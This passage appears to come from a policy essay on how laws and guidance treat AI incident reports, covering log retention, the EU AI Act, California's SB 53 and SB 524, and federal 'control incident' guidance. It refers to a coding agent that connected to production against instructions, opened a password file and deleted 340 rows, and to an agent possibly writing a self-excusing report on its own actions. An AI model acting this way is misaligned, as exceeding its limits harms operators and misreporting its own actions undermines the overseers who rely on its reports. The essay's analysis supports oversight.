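The rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which cover the most capable models, have applied since August 2025, and a code of practice gives the details. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that asked developers for the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of its root causes. How much a developer can reconstruct depends on what it logged, so a developer with poor logs could meet that standard with a thin report.

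Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a report of a critical safety incident must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach a log, so the state has to take the report's faithfulness largely on trust. The law does forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which could cover some misleading omissions as well as lies.

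Probably neither law would apply if an ordinary coding agent deleted 340 rows. The agent isn't a high-risk system under the EU Act, and the damage is far below the threshold in California's law, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The head of engineering has a log only because the company or its software supplier decided to keep one.

The federal guidance fits the case much better. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises limits its operator set. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. Connecting to production after an instruction to stay in staging could well qualify. If the agent had opened the password file and stopped there, that might have been a "near-miss", which the guidance also covers. But the practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for organisations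 that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks.

According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and stronger controls before an agent resumes work. Two of its ten practices cover monitoring, including one on validating and securing the monitors. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Following that advice would be a considerable change for leading developers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that they rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

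The White House's AI task force has gone further than the guidance and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Early accounts are more likely to contain mistakes. Anthropic, for example, blamed haste for its claim that Mythos 5 had "believed" it was in a simulation. A rule requiring immediate disclosure should therefore also require the company to preserve the log and correct its first report.

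Companies may also have a reason to record less. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A detailed log can do the same, and a company worried about lawsuits can shorten its retention period long before any incident. A legal minimum retention period would remove that choice for the systems it covers.

### Police reports, where the camera keeps the log

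Lawmakers have addressed AI-written reports more directly in policing. When a tool such as Draft One writes up an arrest, the officer's body-camera footage serves as the log, because neither the officer nor the model composes it.

California's SB 524 requires disclosure, a saved first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it worked from. A defence lawyer who obtains all of this can compare the draft with both the footage and the final report. Reviewers of AI incident reports can rarely make both comparisons. For example, Datadog's drafts can cite their sources, but a reader who receives only the finished postmortem can't tell which sentences an engineer rewrote.

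Footage has the same weaknesses as other logs. An officer may switch the camera on late, and it points in only one direction. A department may delete the recording before anyone asks for it or refuse to release it. Zhu and Chang's condition applies too, because Draft One works from the audio. Suppose a suspect reaches for a pocket during one arrest and stands still during another, but both arrests sound the same. The audio can't be used to tell them apart, so any sentence about the movement has to come from the officer or from a guess. The video might show what happened, but only if the camera was pointing the right way and somebody watches the recording.

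### Whether a report must disclose that AI wrote it

SB 524 covers AI authorship of police reports, but there seems to be no equivalent rule for reports about AI systems. The incident-reporting provisions of the EU AI Act and SB 53 don't require a developer to disclose that a model drafted its report, or that the same model was under investigation. As Johnson reports it, the federal agencies' warning about AI monitors concerns supervision rather than authorship.

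Article 50 of the EU Act comes closest. It requires disclosure when somebody publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. A company's public account of a serious AI incident might well count. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, which a company can arrange by having an employee read and approve the report. The duty also would not apply to a confidential report to a regulator, because that isn't published.

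Even if a company answers for whatever it submits, knowing who wrote a report helps the regulator decide where to look for false statements. The regulator can penalise a false statement whoever wrote it, but has to discover it first. If the reporting model and the subject model are the same, the regulator might have a second model reread the passages that excuse the subject. If a person wrote the report from memory, the regulator would do better to check the times and quantities.

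Even without a law, a company could require every incident report to include the name and version of the model that wrote it, whether the report is about that same model, and a list of the logs the model received. It could also keep the first draft for as long as the final report. The head of engineering could then quickly find out whether the agent had written the report on its own actions and whether it had seen the whole log.
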